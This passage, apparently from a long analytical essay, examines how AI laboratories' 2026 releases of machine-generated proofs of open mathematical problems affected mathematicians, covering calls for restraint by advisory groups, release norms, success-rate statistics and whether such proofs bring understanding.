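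Avigad also advises mathematicians to work on harder problems. He thought there was still room for this because AI had so far solved problems by combining available techniques. His essay appeared on 5 October, the day before OpenAI's release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code".

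### Too many ideas for too few people

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, already believed in September that AI was doing more than combining old techniques. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) writes that the systems he had worked with were producing "beautiful new ideas". He compares researchers' position to that of students he knew as an undergraduate, who could understand new mathematics but gave up on research because others were so much faster. He expects everyone to be too slow now, but thinks it would be a mistake for the whole profession to give up for that reason.

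Sahai imagines that an AI designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant using principles no human had thought of. A mathematical guarantee of its safety would apply only to a model of the plant. People would need to understand that model, the evidence for it and its uncertainties before building the plant. He therefore wants many research groups to spend a term or a year on a single set of AI ideas. He answers the objection that AI will make each researcher so productive that fewer are needed by saying that there is a limit to how fast people can reach deep understanding.

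Sahai thinks understanding solutions is the scarce step, whereas Tao wrote in his September thread that finding problems is. Tao evidently saw merit in Sahai's essay, since he gave feedback on it and published it on his own blog, and by October he was making a similar point. Work on understanding solutions might also ease the shortage of problems, because a group that spends a year on a machine proof could well find new questions. But Sahai's plan requires long-term funding for many more people, and society may not provide it, even though he gives a good reason to pay for this work.

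### The cost of leaving a problem unsolved

A person can accept everything Tao says about scarcity and still want the answers now. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who helped build Prove2Me, spent a couple of years of graduate school on quantum parallel repetition, one of the problems OpenAI solved in August. He had mixed feelings about seeing it solved, but he also wrote of the problems in that release, "I deeply care about the answers to these questions" (Yuen, 2026, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*).

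Not knowing an answer can also waste years of work. Most experts had guessed wrong about Aaronson and Kuperberg's question, so anyone working to prove the expected answer was trying to prove something false. OpenAI's October release also included a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, so anyone looking for such an algorithm can now stop. If laboratories left problems like these alone so that people could learn from them, some of those people would spend their careers on a hopeless task.

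This argument is consistent with Tao's premises about supply but not with the value he places on keeping a problem open. Tao replies that the answer is often the least valuable part. This is convincing for Navier–Stokes, since a proof either way would hardly change how engineers compute flows. It is less convincing for a question about whether a faster algorithm exists, because people outside mathematics may want to use the algorithm. The medallists add in their declaration that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills. Aaronson has little patience with calls for laboratories to hold back, which he thinks serve mathematicians' careers more than the public. Karthik, Sahai and Xue (2026) make a gentler version of this point in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, asking their colleagues whether they have tied the worth of their work too closely to producing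 results and showing ability.

### Defending the results without defending the release

OpenAI defends its results and its conduct. At a press briefing on 8 September, Bubeck emphatically denied that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had influenced the company's proof, Scientific American reports. Before the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Aaronson writes that OpenAI released the results on the group's recommendation, but the company says only that it drew on the group's advice about how to release them. It also promises better citations and explanations next time.

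Calegari called the release a watershed, but he also calls the papers "atrociously written" and says they violate mathematicians' standards of attribution. He would still rather his colleagues reform how they hire, publish and train students, because they have far more control over that than over companies worth trillions of dollars. Aaronson wants mathematicians to hold the companies' "feet to the fire" on their conduct in mathematics and on the much larger matter of AI safety. Tim Santens, who had considered the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction", said in his response to Proofs and Prompts that much could be said about the laboratories' behaviour.

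Most of the benefits these people describe do not depend on a hurried release. A proof released three months later with a readable paper would lead to at least as many new questions, and the delay would matter little to people who had waited decades for the answer. But a laboratory that waits may lose the credit. On 23 November, OpenAI released its proof of Valiant's conjecture only hours after Anthropic released its own.

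## The case for laboratories leaving open problems to mathematicians

Some mathematicians think OpenAI and Anthropic should not have been competing over Valiant's conjecture at all. They want laboratories to stop running unreleased models on advanced open problems. Others would accept such work if mathematicians set the terms. OpenAI received both kinds of advice a week before its October release.

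### The Advisory Group's request to stop

On 21 September OpenAI announced that the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its mathematicians, who were discussing how to inform the field. The same day, nine academics introduced themselves as the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. They are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten are Fields medallists, but only Hairer was among the 25 who launched the declaration of 11 September.

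OpenAI had approached some of the nine about joining an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited the others. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) attributes OpenAI's approach to the medallists' declaration. He writes that the members take no money and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality terms. He concedes that the companies can ignore the group or use it for publicity. But he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to release results properly could hardly complain later about bad releases. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics for this if they had been interested in academic standards.

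AGMAI published its first advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. In the opening paragraph, the members object that laboratories are using models that the wider scientific community cannot access, and write that "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models." The rest is advice for laboratories that carry on. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. The group makes a longer list of requests for results that nobody understands yet. The table compares the main ones with what OpenAI reported doing a week later.

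| AGMAI's advice, 29 September | OpenAI's release, 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Will continue, to speed up work on tools for scientists |
| Use a repository that no laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository; still exploring community-hosted ones |
| Give the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing |
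| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave statistics on attempted problems |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Gave Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| Cite the sources of ideas and write readable papers | Promised to improve this in future releases |
| Fund work on understanding the results, with nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

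OpenAI therefore followed much of the advice on disclosure but rejected the request to stop. That request also came too late for many of the results. The manuscripts that Aaronson links to on the Unique Games Conjecture and integer multiplication are dated 23 September, six days before the advice. The manuscript on his and Kuperberg's question is dated 5 October. A manuscript's date may differ from the date when the model found the proof.

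It is also unclear how many mathematicians want a halt. The group received more than 600 replies to a survey and says its recommendations have the support of "a clear plurality", which can be less than half. The survey was about how to release results responsibly, so it is poor evidence of how many respondents wanted the laboratories to stop.

### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work"

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) takes a harder line. Mathematicians founded it in September to protect their subject "from the jaws of AI companies" (*The Association for Human Mathematics*, 2026). According to AHM's *Members* page, members promise not to give commercial AI companies labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts. They can also join an "AI-free caucus", whose members do not use AI models in research at all.

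The association responded to OpenAI's October release the next day, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM 2026). It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central premise, and said the company had therefore disregarded the norms that keep mathematics trustworthy and in the public interest. It called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

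The accusation about AGMAI is only partly right. OpenAI did reject the group's request to stop testing, but the group had also advised laboratories to release any significant results as soon as possible. Keeping finished proofs secret would also have gone against its advice.

A Lean certificate removes most doubts about whether a theorem is true, but many of the October papers lacked one. A certificate also cannot show whether a paper credits the people whose ideas it uses. Calegari, who welcomed the results, also complained about attribution. These faults are a good reason to demand better papers, but they do not show that the model should never have worked on the problems.

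The remark about consent drew the most ridicule. Aaronson imagines the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those bizarre identities. Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, had sent Hardy pages of formulas in 1913, mostly without proofs. Aaronson considers it a core principle that anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve a mathematical problem.

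He is right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. Ramanujan's notebooks also left other people with decades of work, and mathematicians are glad to have them. But Ramanujan worked with Hardy at Cambridge for years, and Hardy could ask him questions. In October, mathematicians outside OpenAI had no access to the model that wrote the papers. The association's complaint makes more sense as an objection to this lack of access, and to the unpaid work of understanding the papers, than as a claim to a veto over theorems.

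### A resource built over generations

The best argument for restraint is that when a company solves an open problem with a model that learned from mathematicians' papers, it takes something they had built together and had expected to keep learning from. A problem becomes valuable after someone poses it and many people try it, fail, and publish what they learned, and it can be solved for the first time only once. In the medallists' declaration, Tao and his colleagues call famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses" and point out that AI systems build on a vast body of earlier human work.

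This argument does not require anyone to own the problem. Nobody owns the fish in the open sea, and a single boat does no harm by catching some, but people have good reason to object when a fleet far larger than all the others arrives.

Problems differ from fish in that people can keep working on them after they are solved, by looking for a shorter proof or one that explains more. Lei and Ren did this for Navier–Stokes within three months. But people cannot recover the incentive to solve the problem first, or the uncertainty about whether a solution exists.

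The medallists write that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care", but the computational biologist Lior Pachter argues in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) that the profession has not done so. If he is right, mathematicians have a weaker claim to be the natural guardians of open problems, though a company testing a product would not necessarily do better.

### Who gains and who pays

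AGMAI's members urge laboratories not to use mathematical results as marketing, because of the "substantial negative externalities" for mathematicians. A negative externality is a harm to people outside a transaction. Here, the company gets headlines from a proof that nobody understands, while others have to check it, find its sources and explain it. In *Why are we even doing all this?*, a satire on the October release, the physicist Gambhir (2026) congratulates OpenAI on outsourcing this "tedious, unprestigious, and unprofitable work" to mathematicians. Students are also harmed if the problems they were training on are no longer open.

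By a rough calculation, understanding the solutions would take far longer than producing them. According to OpenAI, the average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. For 372 problems, that is about 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks of continuous running, not counting failed attempts. If a specialist needs a month to understand each solution, understanding them all would take one person 31 years. The month is a guess, and it may be far too short for a proof like that of the Unique Games Conjecture.

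Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less worried about this. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that it may take a community of mathematicians to understand what an AI system produces, as it has for some human proofs, and that this is not necessarily bad. Even if he is right, someone has to pay those mathematicians. AGMAI wants the companies to pay and existing nonprofit institutions to distribute the money, so that a laboratory cannot decide which of its results people study. This would remove much of the unfairness without stopping the research.

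### Computing power and access to models

Mathematicians cannot match the computing power that the laboratories use on their biggest targets, such as Navier–Stokes. But many researchers can afford three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and for most of the October results they lacked the model rather than the computing power.

The Leiden Declaration had raised this concern before the summer. It grew out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025, and Scientific American describes the long debates behind its 11 pages. One of its principles, listed in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), is that mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt AI. That choice is worth less if mathematicians who decline to use AI, or have no access to it, lose their problems to those who use it.

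Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who co-wrote the declaration, applied it to OpenAI's unit-distance proof in May. In a New York Times article quoted by New Savanna (2026), he complained that the company had produced a flashy video about a model that nobody outside could use, and had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts or training data. OpenAI has since become more open about its methods, but it still withholds its best models for a time.

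AGMAI wants equal access to powerful models. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, summarises the aim as avoiding a hierarchical divide in world science. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) likes this part of the advice and reads it to mean that laboratories would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access than by solving the problems themselves.

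Equal access would address the complaint about fairness, but it could worsen the shortage of good problems that Tao warned about. Thousands of mathematicians with the October model would probably use up good problems faster than OpenAI did. They would be more likely to choose problems they understood and to explain the solutions, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did with their algorithm. Still, anyone who mainly wants to conserve problems should be wary of equal access.

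### Research on mathematicians' terms

A student event at the California Institute of Technology shows what mathematicians can achieve by negotiating. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reports that undergraduates planned a "Mathathon" for 100 teams to attack open problems with AI. They asked Anthropic for a million dollars in computing credits, expecting a much smaller counteroffer, and got the full amount. OpenAI promised to match it. About 2,000 people then signed an open letter against the event, and another 2,000 applied to be participants or judges.

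Tao and Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech, got the organisers and some of the critics talking. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that the teams look for new proofs of old results. Under the new plan, teams work for 40 hours, and some then spend two months improving and writing up their results with mentors. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship as the talks began, and Anthropic and the organisers later parted by mutual agreement. A nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over. The critics won better terms for an event that mathematicians controlled, but we can infer little from this about whether a laboratory would accept such terms for its own research.

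In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and also took a middle position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with industry, "guided by the mathematics community". AHM's members would break their first commitment if they joined a partnership with a commercial AI company.

### Whether restraint would hold

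Tao calls a ban technically infeasible. Aaronson agrees that nobody could enforce one, because anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription will soon have similar abilities. A rule against using internal models would therefore protect a problem only until a similar model went on sale. A few months of protection could still be valuable, since Alpöge and Buckmaster wanted only a few weeks to make their proofs about fluids readable.

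AGMAI addressed its request to every laboratory, but neither company stopped. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof, which he found with an internal Claude model, begins a week after the request. If OpenAI alone had stopped, Valiant's conjecture would still have been proved on 23 November, because Anthropic proved it first. Some of the several hundred problems in OpenAI's October release would probably have stayed open longer, since Anthropic was announcing far fewer results. A laboratory that stopped alone would therefore only delay the solution of some problems, while its rival got the credit for the famous ones.

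A joint promise would be more stable than one laboratory's promise. The two companies' statement on cryptography in December shows they can agree to withhold results when publishing them might endanger the public. But they withheld methods they had already found, and did not promise to stop looking for more. A promise about open problems would also have to include Google DeepMind and other competitors, and outsiders could not easily check it. A laboratory could run its model in secret and announce nothing, while mathematicians worked on problems it had already solved.

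AHM's boycott requires no agreement between companies. OpenAI's May announcement was more convincing because nine outside mathematicians had studied the proof. If mathematicians like them refused to do this, a laboratory would find it harder to show that a result was important. But with Lean, laboratories depend less on outside experts to check that a proof is correct, and the boycott works only if most of those experts join it.

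So far most mathematicians have not joined AHM. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) counts 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of whom did not use AI in their research. Aaronson is right that the members speak only for themselves. The medallists' declaration had nearly 8,000 endorsements by 22 September, according to Hairer, but the medallists do not ask laboratories to stop. More than 3,000 people have signed the Leiden Declaration, according to Gowers' *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign, though he has no major objection to the text. These numbers cannot be added together, because one person may have signed several statements. Joining AHM is also a bigger commitment than signing a declaration, so we should expect fewer people to do it.

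Tao signed the medallists' declaration but is not a member of AGMAI. He has published posts by both AGMAI and AHM on his blog, but he has also published more hopeful ones by Calegari and Sahai, so publishing a post is not a sign that he agrees with it. In 2025 he tested AlphaEvolve with Google DeepMind, which is the kind of work that AHM's members give up. His warning about scarce problems is one of the best reasons for laboratories to hold back, but on 5 September he proposed that they compete to be first with new insights, which would require them to keep working on mathematics.

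## How fast open problems are being solved

Tao's warning depends on how fast open problems are solved and how fast new ones are found, but he gave no figures for either rate. Nearly all the available figures are about solving problems, and the largest set comes from OpenAI's release of 6 October.

### The October release in figures

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 result families, each containing all the manuscripts that bear on one problem. By 18 October the catalogue had shrunk to 719 manuscripts, still in 372 families, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems. It therefore produced results on about 9.3 per cent of them.

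Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes OpenAI's results as either resolving a problem or making substantial progress on it. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, 63 per cent of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27 per cent are solved in special cases. The table gives these shares as rounded numbers of problems.

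| Outcome | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 37 | 0.9% |
| No published result | 3,628 | 90.7% |

Solving a special case of a good problem can leave the rest worth studying. Leonhard Euler dealt with the exponent 3 in Fermat's Last Theorem in the eighteenth century, and mathematicians went on learning from the rest of the problem for another two hundred years. So for Tao's purposes, the number of problems used up is closer to 234 than to 372.

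Some of the 234 may also turn out to be wrong. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three concerned the algebraicity of Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. OpenAI keeps a public history of such changes. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted 14 repairs besides the three withdrawals, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level.

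In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent, were found to be faulty within four days. The true share is probably higher, because most of the manuscripts can have had few readers by then. About 42 per cent of the results, or 156, came with a complete Lean proof, which would not have compiled with a sign error in it. But nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

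Some of the manuscripts rely on others, so an error in one can spread. OpenAI's 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers uses two other new results from the same release. Both were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Four other papers in the release cite the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That result is much safer to rely on because it has a Lean proof, someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check, and the formal statement is only nine lines long.

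Even so, errors are unlikely to change the total much. If one in ten of the 216 results without a complete Lean proof turned out to be wrong, about 350 results would remain, or 8.8 per cent of the problems tried.

### What a solution costs

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result amounts to between one and 20 million tokens, worth very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. OpenAI's agents had produced at least 6,500 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was an exception to the standard procedure and presumably took far more than three hours.

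This average leaves out the failures. The model tried almost 11 problems for each one on which it produced a result. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is less than a university spends in a year on a doctoral student, who usually doesn't settle an open problem in that time.

The price of solving an open problem may have fallen quickly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published at the start of August, presented results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) noted OpenAI's claim that each result had cost less than 2,000 dollars, but also that there was no word on how many other problems had used up that much money without being solved. A few weeks later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted a blog that had heard from "inside sources" that OpenAI had tried about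 500 problems to get its ten solutions.

If the rumour was right and the failures cost as much as the successes, each success in August cost up to 100,000 dollars, at least nine times the October estimate. The choice of problems may explain some of the difference. OpenAI said that there had been no progress on the main question in each of the August problems for at least a decade, and a list of 4,000 problems probably included easier ones.

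### Why the success rate jumps about

The August rumour implies a success rate of 2 per cent. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement, and the October figure is 9.3 per cent. These rates are a poor measure of one company's progress, because they would mean that its models improved sharply in September and lost most of that ability within two weeks.

A change in the list of problems better explains the numbers. The 45 per cent figure probably refers to the results OpenAI announced on 21 September, when it said its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. A hundred solutions at that rate would imply a list of about 220 problems. If OpenAI later included those 220 in its list of 4,000, the remaining 3,780 would have produced about 272 results, a rate of 7.2 per cent. The same model could therefore have achieved 45 per cent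 in September and 9.3 per cent in October if OpenAI first gave it the problems that looked most promising.

So a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which problems were attempted. To assess Tao's claim, it would help to know how the model did on the problems that mathematicians value most. *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (ProofAtlas, 2026) is one attempt to identify these. Language models compare problems in pairs on criteria such as the significance of a solution, reach across fields and fame. A statistical model then combines the judgments into a ranking of 1,273 candidates. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus.

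Leech and colleagues count 90 of the top 500 problems, or 18 per cent, among OpenAI's October results. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model solved only 8.1 per cent of the other 3,500. On these figures, important problems were no less likely to be solved than others. Their importance may even have helped, because famous problems come with a large literature of partial results and half-tested ideas, and because a company will spend more on them.

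This is the best numerical evidence for Tao's view, but it is not very strong. Some of the 90 may be special cases. ProofAtlas's 6 October edition lists 243 of the 500 problems as open with some subcases solved, and only six as having a claimed solution under review. Also, important problems aren't always fruitful. The ranking gives credit for fame and practical impact, whereas Tao cares about what people learn on the way to a solution.

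### Lists that somebody else drew up

A company has less freedom to pick its targets when it tries every problem on a list that outsiders compiled. Several such trials took place before September, and an unsigned slide deck, *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), collects their results up to June.

In January, an agent called Aletheia, based on Google's Gemini, went through 700 Erdős problems that the database listed as open. Human reviewers judged 13 of the outcomes meaningful. Nine were existing solutions the agent had found in the literature, so only four looked new. The reviewers also had to work through 137 flawed papers.

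In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus tried 353 Erdős problems already stated in Lean and solved the nine mentioned earlier. It also tried 492 conjectures from the OEIS, the online encyclopedia of number sequences, and proved 44. Many OEIS conjectures are observations that someone made about a sequence and nobody has followed up.

| Date (2026) | System | List | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
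| January | Aletheia | Erdős problems listed as open | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | AlphaProof Nexus | Erdős problems stated in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| May | AlphaProof Nexus | OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| August | OpenAI's internal model | Problems stuck for a decade | about 500 (rumoured) | 10 | 2% |
| October | OpenAI's internal model | OpenAI's own list | about 4,000 | 234 | 5.9% |

AlphaProof Nexus had a higher success rate on the OEIS problems in May than OpenAI's model had on its own list in October, but this does not show that it was better at mathematics, because the lists were different. The two Erdős rows are a fairer comparison, and the rate there quadrupled in four months. Those lists also differ, however, because the second contained only problems that somebody had already formalised.

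Tao keeps a page recording AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and he states there that it is not a benchmark. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the page distinguishes solutions that AI produced alone from those that built on existing literature or on work with people. It also separates full solutions from partial results, unconfirmed candidates and incorrect proofs. These distinctions make the page a better guide to what AI has done than any total, but it can't be used to calculate a reliable success rate, because people who try a problem with AI and fail need not report it.

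Tao has also said that the easy successes on this list show "more about speed than difficulty". A model can try hundreds of neglected questions in the time a person needs to read about one. In early 2026, that was a good reason not to make too much of the totals. It became less convincing in May, when an OpenAI model refuted the unit-distance conjecture, number 90 on the list, which able people had failed to resolve for decades. In August OpenAI resolved numbers 146 and 180, two questions about how many links a network can have before it must contain a particular pattern.

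Epoch AI collects open problems from mathematicians, who can confirm whether an answer is right. AI first solved one in March, when GPT-5.4 Pro answered a question about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The contributor confirmed the answer. But according to the slide deck, the collection tests final answers rather than proofs, so a mathematician may learn even less from a success there than from a badly written paper.

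### Problems solved and problems found

All these figures are about open problems being solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) points out that professional Go players could keep competing after machines overtook them, whereas "once a theorem is proven it stays proven." Only new problems can therefore keep the number of open problems from shrinking.

Let S be the number of fruitful problems at the start of a year, and let D be the number that people and machines solve during it. Mathematicians find some new fruitful problems in the course of other work; call that number a. Each solved problem also leads, on average, to r new ones. At the end of the year the stock is

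S + a + rD − D = S + a − (1 − r)D

If r is 1 or more, the stock never shrinks, however fast AI becomes. If r is below 1, the stock shrinks as soon as D exceeds a/(1 − r).

Suppose the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried are the only fruitful ones, and AI solves 234 of them every three months, or 936 a year. Suppose also that mathematicians find 200 new ones a year in the course of other work. If solutions lead to no new problems, the stock of problems falls by 736 a year and runs out in about five and a half years. If every two solutions lead to one new problem, the stock falls by 268 a year and lasts about 15 years. If every ten solutions lead to nine new problems, it grows by about 106 a year.

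The number of solved problems is the same in all three cases. Tao could therefore be right or wrong whatever OpenAI announces next, and pointing to all the problems still unsolved doesn't refute him. Counting only the fruitful problems among the 4,000 would not change the result much. If a fifth are fruitful, and mathematicians find new fruitful ones at a fifth of the assumed rate, the stock and all the flows are five times smaller, so the stock runs out at the same time.

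Still, faster solving makes the position of Tao's critics harder to defend. At 234 solutions a year, the stock in the example holds steady if each solution leads to about 0.15 new fruitful problems, or one for every seven solutions. At 936 a year, each must lead to 0.79, and if AI doubles its speed again, 0.89. As AI solves more problems, its solutions must come closer to replacing the problems they use up, and the number of good questions people think of in other ways matters less.

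### Can anyone measure the supply?

Nobody seems to publish a yearly count of new fruitful problems, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce a good one, since it may take decades to learn whether a problem is fruitful. But some projects measure related things.

The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 are already in Lean, and invites people to have their AI agents work on them. A snapshot of the site showed 75 agents working on 71 problems. At 936 solutions a year, the list would last 61 years if no problems were added. But most of these problems belong to the ocean in Tao's comparison, and the site doesn't say how much of it is drinkable. The site also keeps a public "graveyard" of failed attempts with the reasons for each failure. Tao has not been able to get that much information about failures from the companies.

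ProofAtlas might provide better evidence of whether the supply of open problems is deteriorating. When someone solves a problem in its top 500, another takes its place, and the site publishes the changes between editions. If the replacements kept losing in comparisons with the problems they had replaced, that would suggest the supply was deteriorating. The result would still depend on language models' judgments, and it would take several editions to tell a trend from noise.

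A third source of evidence is First Proof, whose questions come from mathematicians' unpublished research. They are a small sample of the questions that come up in ordinary work, rather than a list of famous problems, and these are the questions that *a* in the example is supposed to count. Experts judged that Aletheia had solved six of the ten questions in February's first batch. For the second batch, in June, *AI and Math State of the Art* lists seven clean solutions, two that needed minor fixes and one that was wrong, although it credits the most accurate single system with only six.

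Ten questions is a small sample, and it favours questions that can be answered, because the people who set the first batch already had the answers. Still, the results suggest that AI can now answer many new questions almost as soon as someone asks them. Timothy Gowers drew this conclusion in May, after ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour. He thinks it is no longer enough for a problem to be open; it must also be too hard for a language model.

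If AI immediately solved 70 per cent of the 200 new problems in the example, only 60 a year would reach the stock. To keep the stock steady, each solution would then have to lead to 0.94 new fruitful problems instead of 0.79. This calculation illustrates Tao's flattened difficulty landscape. The First Proof results are the only evidence here about the size of this effect.

The loss is greatest among moderately difficult problems. In an interview published on 15 October, Tao said that these problems let students and postdoctoral researchers develop expertise and show what they can do, EconoTimes reports. Few of them would appear on anyone's list of the top 500 problems. They are also the most likely to be solved with three hours of computing, so young mathematicians could run short of suitable problems while many famous ones remained unsolved. By then, Tao had read only about ten of the October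 papers, and nobody had said how many of the 234 solved problems were moderately difficult.

### The problems that resisted

OpenAI's figures also contain the best evidence against a rapid depletion. Its model, then one of the strongest mathematical systems in the world, tried about 4,000 problems and produced nothing to publish on roughly 3,628 of them.

How reassuring this is depends on how hard the model tried. OpenAI gave the average computing time for its results, but not for the problems its agents failed to solve. If the agents also spent about three hours on each failure, most of the 3,628 problems have had only a brief attempt. Many might be solved with an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes, but at $5 million a problem, trying all of them that way would cost about $18 billion. Until computing gets much cheaper, a company will have to choose which problems to attempt, and it will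 probably choose well-known ones.

The November results make the remaining problems look less likely to stay open. Only about a dozen of these results are famous, so they barely change the count, but two of them completed work that OpenAI had left unfinished in October. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, which Tao called the biggest advance on the problem in five decades, put the limit on the zeros' real part at 7/8. Within seven weeks, Alpöge and Claude had lowered it to 1/2. OpenAI's slight improvement on the fast Fourier transform was followed just as quickly by an exact answer. These two cases suggest that the hundred or so problems the model solved only in special cases may soon be solved in full.

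The 6 October edition of the ProofAtlas list, which contains the 500 problems that language models ranked as the most important in mathematics, includes a minimum spanning tree problem. Khanna, Putterman and Song solved it with AI on 23 November, less than seven weeks later.

One proof can also settle several problems at once, so a count of announcements can understate how many have been solved. The same list includes Artin's primitive root conjecture, one case of which concerns repeating decimals. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857..., repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for a fraction with denominator 7. The conjecture implies that for infinitely many primes p, the expansion of 1/p also has the longest possible period, p − 1 digits. Christopher Hooley proved in 1967 that Artin's conjecture follows from a suitably general form of the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge's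 proof covers the functions that Hooley needed, it has also settled Artin's conjecture without further work.

OpenAI could do a lot to settle the matter by giving its next model the same 4,000 problems and publishing the results. If the new model solved 2 per cent of the remaining 3,628, or about 73 problems, mathematicians would have reason to think that the rest were hard for AI in some lasting way, and could start to ask why. If it solved another 9 per cent, or about 330, the results would show no sign of the frontier Tao has been looking for.

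## Whether machine proofs bring understanding and new problems

Giving a new model the same 4,000 problems would show whether AI is still improving, but not how many new problems its solutions lead to. In the example, the stock of fruitful problems either ran out in five and a half years or kept growing, depending on that number. People usually find a new problem in an old solution by taking an idea from it and asking where else the idea works, which requires understanding the solution.

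### A proof to check and a proof to understand

If you add up the odd numbers starting from 1, you always get a square: 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. You can prove this with algebra. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². You can also prove it with a picture. Wrapping three tiles around two sides of a single tile makes a 2 by 2 square, adding five more makes a 3 by 3 square, and so on. A computer can check the algebra, but the picture lets you see where the squares come from, and from it you might think to try the same thing with cubes. Wrapping layers of blocks around a cube gives 1 + 7 + 19 = 27, and the pattern continues.

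In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) use a similar distinction to argue that AI has not "solved" mathematics. On what they call the logical notion, a proof is a derivation that a machine can check without understanding it. On the intelligible notion, a proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to other experts and use to make further progress. They hold that a genuine proof must satisfy both notions.

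The two notions used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated derivation without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce the derivation without the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede accept that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes provides certainty, but they doubt that the accompanying manuscript gave mathematicians much understanding, so they call the result an answer and not a solution. They are equally critical of insight without complete proof. William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces was full of insight, but his published proofs had gaps, and critics complained in 1993 that such work could block a field instead of inspiring it.

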